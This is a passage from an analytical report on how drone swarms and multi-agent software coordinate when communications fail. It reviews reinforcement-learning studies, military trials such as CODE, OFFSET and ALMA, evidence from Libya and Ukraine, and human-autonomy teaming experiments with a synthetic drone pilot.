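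Missed meetings help B to estimate p. Suppose B starts out 95% sure that A is working, and a working scout makes nine meetings in ten. After one missed meeting the probability is

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.66

which is just high enough for B to keep to Y. After two missed meetings it falls to about 0.16, and B should search X. The calculation treats the two absences as independent. A headwind that makes A late once could easily make it late again, in which case the second absence tells B less than this figure suggests.

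The model can also be out of date. Suppose A finds fog over X and lowers its value for X from 9 to 6. A now prefers Y. B's copy still has the old value of 9, so B expects A to search X and also goes to Y. Nobody searches X, and the total is 7. If A had sent one message about the fog, B would have gone to X and the total would have been 15.

### Teams that learn to cope with lost messages

Engineers have recently trained teams of software agents to coordinate in simulation. In reinforcement learning, the agents try actions and gradually favour those that earn higher scores. Researchers can then delete messages between them and measure how far the scores fall.

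In *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026) trained each agent to simulate its silent teammates. The agents normally share their observations, such as their positions. At each step, a neural network on every agent predicts how all these observations will change. If a teammate's message doesn't arrive, the agent uses the prediction instead.

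An ordinary predictor tries to be equally accurate about every move it sees during training, including many bad moves that the agents later give up. Kafadar and colleagues give each training step a weight of

w = max(0, 1 + λÂ)

where Â measures how much better an action turned out than expected. With λ set to 1, as in their tests, a step that went one unit better than expected counts double, and a step that went at least one unit worse counts for nothing. (They then rescale the weights within each batch.) The predictor therefore concentrates on moves that the team is likely to repeat.

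They tested this on five tasks with two to four agents. In the HearSee task, one agent sees the target but not its own position, while the other sees both agents' positions but not the target. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| Task | All messages arrive | None arrive, ordinary predictor | None arrive, weighted predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee, 2 agents | −24.4 | −102.6 | −37.5 |
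| SimpleSpreadXY, 2 agents | −153.8 | −213.8 | −188.9 |
| SimpleSpreadXY, 4 agents | −834.4 | −1264.4 | −1133.6 |
| SpreadBlindfold, 3 agents | −423.4 | −422.0 | −424.6 |
| SpeakerListener, 2 agents | −27.2 | −27.0 | −27.4 |

In HearSee, the weighted predictor recovered about five-sixths of the points that the ordinary predictor lost when messages stopped. In SimpleSpreadXY with four agents, it recovered less than a third. Losing every message made almost no difference in the last two tasks, so they can't show which predictor is better.

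Even a little contact helped greatly. When a fifth of the messages arrived in HearSee, the ordinary predictor scored −35.9 instead of −102.6, and the weighted one scored −26.3, close to its result with perfect links. This suggests that meeting occasionally or receiving a few messages through jamming could help machines coordinate.

However, these tests only blocked messages and did not include the loss of a teammate. The software that chooses actions receives predicted observations in the same form as real ones, with no explicit sign that the link has failed. In the two-scout example, software like this could keep predicting the movements of a scout that had crashed. Focusing on successful moves might make this worse, because a damaged teammate is likely to behave in ways the predictor learned to ignore.

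Other researchers make the agents less dependent on messages. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes one method that randomly deletes messages during training and another that stores recent messages in case new ones fail to arrive. It also notes that most such work still deals with particular scenarios.

*UC-PSRO* (2026), a study of simulated opposing swarms, removed more and more messages as training went on. In tests, the trained agents succeeded more often as more messages were deleted, which implies that the messages hindered them more than they helped. The paper has no firm explanation, but it suggests that training pushed each agent to commit to its own route instead of waiting for signals from others. If so, the agents became better at their separate jobs, but not necessarily at coordination.

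Agents can also learn which messages are worth sending. *MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first trains a team with unlimited communication, then estimates the value of each message by comparing the team's expected score with and without it. In the two-scout example, A's message that it will search X is worth 3 points because it raises the total from 9 to 12. If B can already see A flying to X, the message is worth nothing. The agents gradually stop sending low-value messages, while a second training term keeps their behaviour close to that of the original team.

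Zuo and colleagues report a method that cuts communication by 80% to 90% while performing about as well as leading methods. Their tests include fights between small units in the video game StarCraft II. Sending less helps when bandwidth is limited or a team wants to stay hard to detect, but it does not necessarily help against jamming. When two messages contain the same useful information, the method is designed to keep only one, so there is no backup if an enemy blocks it.

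Robots can also limit the harm from lost messages by replanning often. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), each robot plans only a short series of moves before it plans again, so one missed message does not spoil a long route. The researchers trained the robots with every message arriving, then tested four robots with up to 95% of messages deleted, running each condition 50 times. Success declined smoothly as losses grew. At 95% the robots did badly, and in one example only one robot finished its task.

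Losing 95% of messages at random can be much less disruptive than near-total jamming. Suppose a robot sends ten messages a second and the simulator deletes 95% of them at random. One still gets through every two seconds on average, which may be enough to keep neighbours' positions up to date. A jammer that transmits for a full minute blocks all 600 messages in a row. Kafadar and colleagues also deleted messages at random, and they list clustered losses, larger teams and physical drones as future work.

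## What has worked in trials and in war?

In trials, small groups of aircraft have continued a mission after losing communications. In Ukraine, some drones can finish an attack after the link to the pilot fails. There is much less public evidence of weapons searching for their own targets in combat, and very little of large groups coordinating while an enemy jams them. Most accounts come from the organisations that built or paid for the machines, and few include failure rates.

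### Perdix: 103 small drones with working links

In October 2016, three US Navy jets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. Each drone weighed 290 g and could fly for about 20 minutes. The Pentagon was developing them for surveillance, not as weapons. It said the swarm had no leader and that the drones made decisions together and adjusted when others joined or left.

Drones coordinate when what one does depends on what another has seen or done. Drones in a light show can fly together without coordinating, because each can follow its own timed route. The Perdix drones apparently did coordinate, but they did so by exchanging messages, and the Pentagon did not report any attempt to jam them. The test was good evidence that small drones can survive release from a jet at 0.6 times the speed of sound. It was weaker evidence that they can organise themselves, and it covered only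 the case where the links between them work.

### CODE: six aircraft without communications or GPS

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early research for the Pentagon, tested aircraft that had lost their communications links in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human commander gave the aircraft objectives. They divided the work among themselves, searched for targets and responded to some that appeared without warning, while a simulated air defence network opposed them. They had neither communications nor GPS for long periods.

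In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigershark drones flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft, and the team made four runs against virtual targets and threats. The defence company Raytheon supplied the software, and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory provided the simulated environment. DARPA (2019) reported that the aircraft achieved their objectives even with communications offline and GPS unavailable. The CODE aircraft could change their plan when a new threat appeared, whereas earlier drones that lost contact went back to their last programmed mission.

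Which communications had failed is not entirely clear. DARPA wrote that the aircraft worked without live human direction, so the operator link was down. But it also wrote that they shared information with "minimal communication", which suggests that some messages still passed between them. If so, CODE is evidence that a group of aircraft can work without its operator, but not that the aircraft can work without hearing from each other.

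The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. The testers scaled the simulated threats to match, which may have kept the time pressure realistic but would not have made the radio conditions realistic. If the faster aircraft flew ten times as far apart, each would receive a hundredth of the signal power from its neighbour, and their links would be much easier to jam.

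DARPA did not announce how many targets the aircraft found or missed. It had paid for the programme and was about to hand it to the Navy, so it had reason to present the results favourably. Even so, CODE is the strongest of the older trials for communications-denied operations, because the testers denied real aircraft both communications and GPS.

### OFFSET: hundreds of vehicles and one commander

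OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) was a DARPA programme to help small infantry units use large numbers of robots in cities. It ended in November 2021 with an experiment at a mock town in Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports more than 300 air and ground vehicles from two competing teams, along with virtual ones that took part in the same mission.

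One team, led by Raytheon BBN, had hoped to bring at least 250 vehicles but ended up with 183 (139 drones and 44 ground robots), according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023). Oregon State University, where Brown and Adams worked, described swarms of "up to 250" in its account of the research.

People made many decisions before the vehicles moved. They built a mission plan from a library of tactics and could rehearse it in simulation. In one tactic, for surveying a building, four drones would inspect the sides and a fifth the roof. DARPA had placed coded tags around the town to represent entrances, bombs and hostile people. During the mission, a single commander in a virtual-reality headset started the plan and could add orders. Central software chose the nearest suitable vehicles for each task, and each vehicle worked out its own path. The drones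 flew for only 10 to 20 minutes before staff had to change their batteries by hand.

The vehicles communicated through one base station, using 4G mobile phone technology. They needed a clear line of sight to the station, so buildings and trees could cut them off even without jamming. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, by Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), notes that two neighbouring drones could not communicate with each other unless both could reach the station, and that this raised the risk of collisions.

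Taranta and colleagues worked for the rival team, at Northrop Grumman, which used a mesh network, where vehicles send messages directly to each other and relay them for vehicles out of range. One user controlled 174 vehicles this way, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

That number may seem to show that the vehicles needed little help, but it does not have to mean that. Taranta and colleagues cite a formula for how many similar robots one person can manage, which researchers call "fan-out":

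fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person takes to instruct it. If each robot can work alone for ten minutes and needs 30 seconds of instruction, one person can manage 21 robots, because they can instruct 20 others while the first one works. A long neglect time would also help a robot keep working when its communications link breaks.

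However, the operator can also raise the fan-out by commanding many robots at once. If a single order takes ten seconds and goes to 50 vehicles, each vehicle uses only 0.2 seconds of the operator's time. The formula then gives a fan-out of 176 even if a vehicle can work alone for just 35 seconds, but such a swarm would depend heavily on its link.

The teams collected their own data. The U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* reports that DARPA invited 35 people to watch, mostly from purchasing and research. OFFSET was an impressive test of scale, but the Raytheon BBN vehicles all used GPS to find their positions, and the published accounts describe buildings blocking links but don't mention an opponent attacking them.

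### Green Wolf: steering around a threat

In July 2026, two US companies, L3Harris and Shield AI, announced a flight test in which drones detected radio threats and responded without human help. L3Harris makes Green Wolf, a small uncrewed aircraft for electronic warfare, and the software that maps the signals. Shield AI makes Hivemind, the software that directs the aircraft. One drone identified an unknown threat and shared what it had found. Hivemind, running on the Green Wolf, then sent the drones behind it through a safer area.

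This was real coordination, because the route of the later drones depended on what an earlier one had detected. It also required a working link to carry the warning. In its announcement, L3Harris (2026) gives the number of drones only as "multiple". It does not mention cutting any link or say how much of the safe area people had marked out beforehand.

The companies had tested the idea in February 2026 in a simulation that included some real equipment. L3Harris (2026) announced that result in March and promised live flights with real transmitters later in the year. The July announcement confirms the flight but does not say whether the threats came from real transmitters, how many threats the drones missed, or how often they turned away from something harmless.

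### ALMA: a drone that chose its target

The Swedish trial in January 2026 went further, because the drone chose what to attack. The trial was part of the weapons maker BAE Systems Bofors' Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme, and the Swedish startup Scaleout Systems supplied the software. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds, found several targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds.

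People had limited the choice in advance. They set the rules for the mission, pressed a button to start it and, according to the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), drew the map the drone relied on. Within those limits, the software decided which object to attack. Under the US directive, that would make the drone an autonomous weapon, even with a pilot ready to take over.

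Reports differ on whether the drone was out of contact. Amir writes that a pilot stood by and that the connection stayed up throughout. Tom's Hardware writes that the mission did not need communication. The developer told TechRadar that its image-recognition software ran "without connectivity" at −18°C. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says only that the drone did not rely on "continuous" radio links to adjust its flight.

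These accounts can all be true if the link was working and the software did not use it. Such a trial is useful evidence, but an enemy who cuts the link may disrupt other things as well. Jamming could also affect satellite navigation, and a drone that misjudges its position may leave the area people mapped for it. The pilot could also have stepped in during the trial, but could not do so in a real attack without a link.

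Tom's Hardware also describes a later demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, in which Scaleout did cut the connection to a computer in a laboratory in Uppsala. The computer kept analysing images and learning while offline, and it sent its most urgent records first when the connection returned. This is close to what the Pentagon, in its roadmap, wanted vehicles to do when they regain contact, but the computer was not tested in flight.

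NATO's technology accelerator supported Scaleout's work on the project with 100,000 euros, training and access to test sites. Tom's Hardware found no official NATO order for the weapon and no use of it in combat.

### What company demonstrations cannot show

Companies have staged several other demonstrations, but none of the reports on them describes anyone cutting the communications links. Airbus flew two drones on two cooperative missions at the 2026 Berlin air show (Airbus, 2026). In California, the startup Scout AI typed an order into its system, and a large language model passed instructions to smaller models on a ground vehicle and on drones. One of the drones then found and destroyed a target, according to TechSpot. In Britain, a demonstration that Janes attended included a swarm of eight quadcopters and a control centre in a shipping container, from which operators could direct one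 or more swarms.

| Trial | Real vehicles | Links that failed | What people fixed beforehand | Who reported the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix, 2016 | 103 | None reported | The missions | The Pentagon |
| CODE, 2019 | 6 | Operator link and GPS; links between aircraft unclear | The objectives | DARPA |
| OFFSET, 2021 | 174 under one user; a fleet of 183 in the other team | Buildings could block some | The plan and the library of tactics | DARPA and the two teams |
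| Green Wolf, 2026 | "Multiple" | None reported | Unclear | L3Harris and Shield AI |
| ALMA, 2026 | 1 | None, according to Amir | The map and the rules of the mission | The companies and the press |

None of these trials combined a large swarm with a deliberate loss of communications. CODE had the most severe communications loss but used only six real aircraft.

A single success also says little about reliability. If a system succeeds in all of n independent tests, the lowest success rate that fits the result with 95% confidence is

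p = 0.05^(1/n)

If a system succeeds in its only test, we can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is at least 5%. Four successes in four tests raise that lower bound to 47%, and raising it to 90% would take 29 successes in a row. The tests would also have to resemble real missions, which is harder to arrange than another flight.

Companies choose the place, weather and targets for their demonstrations, and which flights to announce. On a test range the organisers know what every object is, so the software may never encounter a school bus or a well-made decoy. They usually don't fly an ordinary piloted drone against the same target for comparison. A demonstration can show that something is possible, as ALMA probably did, but not how often the same drone would choose wrongly or whether it would do better than a pilot with a good radio.

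### The claim about Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts published a report on the war in Libya that led many newspapers to announce the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The panel wrote that in 2020 drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys of retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

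This falls well short of proof that a Kargu-2 chose and killed someone by itself. The panel described what the weapon could do and listed it among several that the attackers used. It did not say that a particular Kargu-2 was searching on its own during a particular attack, or identify anyone killed that way. It also wrote that the weapons "remotely engaged" the convoys, which could equally mean that an operator was controlling them from a screen.

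The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had a commercial and legal interest in denying the claim, though its marketing had advertised autonomous features. Wreckage could show that a Kargu-2 was present, but not which mode it was in. Without flight records or a witness from the unit that launched it, the question will probably remain unresolved.

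### Ukraine: finishing an attack on a chosen target

The evidence from Ukraine is much better for a simpler task, which is following a target that a person has already chosen. An operator finds the target through the drone's camera and marks it, and software on the drone then steers it to impact, even if jamming cuts the link. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment and a former drone operator, described this function to Business Insider, according to 24 Канал's Ukrainian news report *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). He said that a large share of modern Ukrainian drones have it.

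One of them is the Hornet, an attack drone that communicates through Starlink. It can lose its signal during a sharp turn or steep dive, so the function is useful even without jamming. Several Ukrainian companies sell similar systems, including an add-on module that fits different types of drone. Zhluktenko stressed that these drones are not fully autonomous weapons, because the operator still chooses the target.

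That choice has little time to become outdated, since a drone flying at 25 metres per second reaches a target 500 metres away in 20 seconds. A drone that searches for an hour, however, has to tell a tank from a tractor on its own.

Operation Spider's Web, in June 2025, lay somewhere between the two. Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in trucks and launched them at parked aircraft. 24 Канал reports that drones that lost their signal continued along programmed routes and automatically hit their assigned targets. People had therefore chosen the targets in advance, which is easier with parked bombers than with moving vehicles. President Zelensky said that 117 drones took part, with a matching number of operators, which suggests that each drone had its own pilot rather than being part of a swarm that divided up the work.

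### How often do these drones hit?

The most widely quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a think tank in Washington. She wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that units now needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a 10–20% success rate requires five to ten drones per successful attack on average, and a 75% rate requires fewer than two.

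The figures are still hard to rely on because they are round numbers with no published count of flights, and the drones with better software may also have had better pilots or easier targets. The success rate without the new software is also uncertain. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, wrote in February 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their target, depending on the operator's skill and the part of the front. That implies 20–40% reached it, about twice the rate Bondar gave for drones without the new software. Some of the difference may be because a drone can reach its target without successfully attacking it.

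The success rate also depends on which drones people count. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, and 40 crash, get shot down or lose their link before the pilot can mark a target. If 45 of the other 60 hit, the software has a success rate of 75%, but only 45% of the drones launched have hit a target. A manufacturer will naturally quote 75%, while a commander deciding how many drones to send needs the lower figure.

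According to 24 Канал, Ukraine's defence ministry reported technology that automates up to 95% of the process of intercepting an enemy drone, with the operator only picking the target. That figure describes how much of the process is automated, but it can easily be mistaken for the share of interceptions that succeed.

Spider's Web doesn't provide a rate either. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, or 35 for every 100 drones it sent. US officials told Reuters that the real number was about 20, or 17 for every 100 drones, and that about ten of those aircraft were destroyed. Several drones may have hit the same aircraft, so the share of drones that hit could be higher. Neither side has published how many drones lost their signal, so outsiders can't compare drones that finished on their own with those piloted to the end.

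### Russian drones and the search for targets

Russia's Lancet loitering munition appears to have a similar function. Videos from 2023 include an on-screen message that it has locked on to a target. Russian units publish their successes, so the videos don't show how often the lock fails.

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service made the stronger claim that another Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, and said that Russia was using it near the city of Sumy. It also published an analysis of the drone's parts, which included a small but powerful computer. Such a computer could run software that recognises vehicles, but it could also run software that helps a pilot or navigates without GPS. The parts alone therefore do not show whether a person or the drone chose the target in any attack.

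The V2U is a more recent case than the Kargu-2, and Ukraine has had wreckage to study. But Ukraine is at war with Russia, so it has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. It has not published how many attacks involved a V2U searching alone, or what those drones hit. Ukraine's claim needs independent confirmation, though it is plausible because the Swedish trial used a small onboard computer for the same purpose.

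### Coordinated groups in combat

Ukraine has used some drones that do coordinate. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. A person assigned the target and approved the use of force. The drones set the timing of their strikes among themselves and adapted if, for example, one was low on battery. This depends on contact between the drones, so the reported missions show that small groups can coordinate in war while their links work, but not what happens after those links fail.

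Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian company, told Business Insider that autonomy also lets one operator control more drones at once, 24 Канал reports. This matters to Ukraine because it has fewer soldiers than Russia, and it would be a reason to use the software even without jamming.

Jamming does not always work, either. In May 2026, 15 Ukrainian soldiers played the enemy in a Swedish-led exercise called Aurora 26, with no more than six in the field at once. They flew ordinary piloted drones, including a cheap Chinese model that tracked a Leopard 2 tank. Opposing NATO units tried to jam the drones and failed, according to the Ukrainian pilots quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game*. The Ukrainians had brought fibre-optic drones in case the radio links failed, but never used them. The pilots were describing their own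 success, however, and their opponents had far less experience than the Russians.

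## What is a synthetic teammate, and do people work well with one?

A synthetic teammate is software that fills one person's role in a team. Besides carrying out orders, it must ask colleagues for the information it needs and send them what they need, at the right moment. In simulator experiments, drone crews with a software pilot scored about as well as crews with a beginner as pilot, but the software was poor at offering information unprompted. Researchers have rarely tested how such teams perform when their members can't exchange messages.

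*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) holds that a useful software agent is a teammate only if the people in the team also accept it as a full member, with a distinct role and a contribution they can identify. By that standard, the same program could be a teammate in one crew and only equipment in another.

### A software pilot for a drone crew

The best-known attempt to build such an agent is the US Air Force Research Laboratory's Synthetic Teammate project. Its engineers built an agent to replace the pilot in a three-person crew that flies a simulated reconnaissance drone. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) describe the agent and the experiments they ran in Arizona with funding from the US Navy's research office.

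The crew has to photograph 11 or 12 targets in a typical 40-minute mission. The navigator plans the route and gives the pilot the speed and height limits for each target. The pilot flies the drone. The photographer sets the camera, agrees on a suitable height and speed with the pilot, takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good. They communicate only by typed messages, and each has information that the others lack.

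The messages about each target should follow a set order: information from the navigator, negotiation between pilot and photographer, and feedback from the photographer. The researchers measure their timing with

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

where I, N and F are the times of the information, negotiation and feedback. If these come at minutes 0, 2 and 3, κ is 3/1, or 3. If the navigator's information does not arrive until minute 2.5, κ falls to 0.5. Any value below 1 means that the pilot and photographer negotiated before they had the navigator's information. If jamming blocked the feedback, there would be no κ to calculate, and the pilot would not know whether to fly on or go round again.

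The engineers built the agent on ACT-R, the rule-based model of human thinking. One part of the agent interprets messages, another decides what to write and when, and another flies the drone. A fourth part keeps track of the situation and supplies context to the other three. The agent has about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

The agent could handle misspelled and ungrammatical messages, but people phrased things in more ways than it could interpret. The researchers therefore gave the human crew members a template for writing to it. They had also planned to run the agent in Ohio while the crews sat in Arizona, but moved its hardware to Arizona because of firewalls and restricted network access. As a result, the experiment never tested the agent over a long-distance link.

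In 120 test runs with simple software partners, the agent scored 889 out of 1,000 for its flying, compared with the 765 that novice human pilots averaged in the main experiment. With human partners, the agent's average fell to 608. The test runs and the experiment differed in other ways too, but the drop fits the researchers' prediction that the agent would do better alone than in a team.

### How the crews performed

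The main experiment compared three types of crew, with ten crews of each type, and each crew flew five missions. In every crew, the navigator and photographer were students new to the task. The pilot was either the software agent, another novice, or an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and offering information at the right times. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) presents the main results, and the 2016 report gives the scores. The first three measures below start at 1,000 points and lose points for mistakes and delays.

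| Average result | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, from 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The software's crews had a higher average team score than the novices' crews, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and ten crews of each type are too few to show that the two were equally good. The software clearly flew worse than the novices and took longer to finish with each target. Its own scores also varied about three times as much as theirs, which would make it hard for a colleague to know what to expect.

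The team score depends most on how quickly the crew takes good photographs, so it can be similar even though the software flew worse. The pilot's score falls when the drone triggers alarms, strays off course or visits targets in the wrong order.

The expert's advantage came at least partly from communication. The software's crews sent fewer status updates and repeated more of their requests. McNeese and his co-authors concluded that these crews relied too much on "pulling" information (asking for it) rather than "pushing" it (sending it before anyone asks). However, the software's crews asked fewer questions about each other's status than the other crews did. Their average barely changed, from 5.5 in the first mission to 5.8 in the last, while the novices' crews dropped from 14.2 to 7.4, which suggests that they were learning to anticipate what their colleagues needed.

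The researchers also introduced surprises, such as a new target in the middle of a mission. The expert's crews had about four times the odds of handling one successfully that the novices' crews had, and about seven times the odds that the software's crews had. The difference between the software's crews and the novices' crews was again small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers later measured how repetitive the messages were. For each minute of a mission, they recorded whether each crew member had sent a message, then calculated how much of the pattern recurred in sequences. In three example missions, the figure was 52% for a crew with the software, 34% for one with a novice and 47% for one with the expert. The regular stretches in the software's crew were often periods when all three members were silent. Crews with the expert may have done best because they had a routine but could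 depart from it, although the expert's skill could also have produced both the pattern and the score.

### When the pilot stopped answering

In four of the 50 missions that crews flew with the software (8%), technical faults made it stop interacting with the crew, even though the people sent it clear messages at the right times. The crews did badly in these missions. Cooke and colleagues treated the four team scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates.

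Excluding the silent missions was reasonable for comparing crews whose pilots were working, but those missions most resembled a lost link. If each silent mission had scored zero and the other 46 had averaged 293, the overall average would have been about 270, still above the novices' 249. The faults therefore probably don't change the comparison of team scores. It would be more useful to know how the navigator and photographer interpreted the silence, since they could not easily tell a broken agent from a broken link.

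Typed chat makes this harder. In an earlier experiment with all-human crews, typed messages went unread for 10.5 seconds on average, whereas speech arrived immediately. In another, researchers blocked particular channels, such as messages from the photographer to the pilot, to see how crews would react. The crews mostly failed to notice, because they were used to late replies.

An agent could send a short "still here" signal every few seconds, so that the crew would notice a fault quickly if the signal stopped. But a crew that has chosen radio silence cannot use such a signal. Even when it can use the radio, the crew would learn from a missing signal only that something had failed, and would still have to guess what the drone was doing.

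*Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system* examines four unplanned failures of autonomous agents and how the people and equipment around them reorganised. Crews with agents seem to struggle to rearrange their work when something new happens, according to *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on teams that work at a distance. The review links these crews' weaker awareness of the situation to the agents' failure to anticipate what others need.

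### Does it matter if people think the pilot is software?

People's expectations of an agent might make them work badly with it, whatever its abilities. To test this, Cooke's team put a human pilot in a separate room and told ten crews that the pilot was a computer and another ten that it was a person. The two groups had almost the same average team score, 256 and 259.

Crews told that the pilot was a computer made 696 suggestions to each other, compared with 511 in the other group, although the gap was large only in some missions. The researchers thought these crews felt a greater need to control the pilot. The crews also liked the pilot more and were keener to work with it again. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) gave a different impression, reporting from preliminary observations that people ignored the supposed agent and sent it terser messages.

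The deception may not have worked well. Afterwards, 90% of the people who had been told that the pilot was a computer said they had suspected a human. The question suggested this possibility, so nobody knows how many had suspected it before being asked. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about prejudice for or against software, but it makes it less likely that expectations alone caused the software pilot's problems.

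### Failures on purpose

The Arizona researchers then studied failures they could control. They recruited 22 pairs of people as navigators and photographers, while a trained experimenter in another room imitated the software pilot, a method known as a "Wizard of Oz" experiment. Each crew flew ten missions, split between two days at least a week apart.

In an "automation failure", part of a display went blank, so a crew member had to get the missing information from a colleague. In an "autonomy failure", the supposed agent made errors such as asking the same question repeatedly, flying on before the photographer was ready, or adjusting the drone's height for the wrong target. The last mission also included a cyberattack.

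Crews got better at overcoming display failures as the missions went on, but they overcame fewer of the agent's failures and did poorly against the cyberattack. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues treat resilience as something that develops while a team keeps up its performance. By that description, these crews became more resilient only to display failures.

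The eight best crews adjusted their communication to the problem. They pushed information 1.18 times a minute in normal conditions, 1.59 times during display failures and 2.04 times when the agent failed. The seven weakest crews responded in much the same way to both kinds of failure, with rates of 0.94, 1.42 and 1.50. The best crews also asked for more information when the agent failed. The total number of messages did not differ significantly between strong and weak crews.

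These figures don't prove that pushing information made crews successful, because the researchers had ranked the crews partly by how many failures they overcame. The solutions also depended on a working chat system, which a photographer with a blank display needed to ask the pilot for the drone's height.

### Can training help?

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of training in 30 crews, again with a person imitating the agent. In "coordination training", the pilot spent one practice mission requesting and sending information much earlier than usual, in the hope that the others would pick up the habit. "Calibration training" showed people the agent's weaknesses and encouraged them to keep trying when it went wrong. A control group received neither.

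The researchers used an anticipation ratio, the number of times people send information divided by the number of times they ask for it. Crews with coordination training had higher ratios, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures, although the researchers had expected the training to help mainly with display failures. A separate report, *Training and Verbal Communications in Human Autonomy Teaming*, also found that this kind of training helped with the agent's failures, but warned that the size of the effect needs more study.

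Calibration training kept people's trust in the agent steadier, but the trained crews did no better than the control group. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, reports that trust was related to team performance in another experiment with a simulated agent. The training result suggests that raising trust may not be enough to raise performance. Crews may simply trust an agent more when the mission is going well.

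The habit of sending information early could help before jamming, because a teammate who already has the next three targets can keep working after the link fails. Johnson and colleagues' experiment came closer to this situation than most, because its display and equipment failures included communication failures. But crews also faced other equipment faults, and the main results do not show how much the training helped with communication failures alone.

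Most of these participants were students at a simulator. Brewer, Baker and colleagues measured trust among crews who worked with armed uncrewed vehicles in live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020 (*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*). Field studies like this one have more realistic equipment and danger, but they make it much harder to repeat the same failure for every crew.

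### Showing people the agent's reasons

Another approach is to show people why an agent recommends something. Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory distinguish three levels of this "transparency". The agent shows what it is doing or proposing at the first level, adds its reasons at the second, and adds what it predicts will happen and how uncertain it is at the third.

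Joseph Mercado, Chen and others tested these levels in 2016. Thirty people directed a simulated group of uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles, and for each task an agent recommended a plan and a backup. The backup was sometimes better, so participants had to judge when to reject the agent's first choice. They made better choices and reported more trust in the agent when they saw more of its reasoning. They did not take longer or report a heavier workload.

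This agent was more of an adviser than a teammate, because the person made every choice. The participants also saw its explanations over a connection that always worked. After a link fails, an operator can't read new explanations, but earlier ones might help. Someone who has watched an agent choose the shorter route ten times, and has read its reasons, can probably guess what it will do next. Mercado's experiment did not test whether people can make such guesses.

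### Calling a play

Sports teams rehearse named plays so that a captain can start a complicated manoeuvre with a word. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman applied this idea to automation. A person names a tactic and adds any limits, and software works out the details. In experiments published in 2005, people supervised simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They generally did better when they could choose between calling plays and steering the robots themselves than when they had only one of these options.

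*Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of the field, describes IMPACT, a system in which the US Air Force developed the idea. An operator chooses a play for several uncrewed vehicles. Agents then compare ways to carry it out, using a model of the task and a method that balances several goals. The operator can change any part of the play while it is running, and the software reassigns vehicles to match. The operator can also authorise agents to respond automatically to events agreed in advance.

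Suppose an operator gives three drones the command "search the river" and forbids them to cross a road. The agents might assign each drone 4 km of river. If one drone turns back with a low battery, the other two can take 6 km each, and the operator does not have to plan their routes again.

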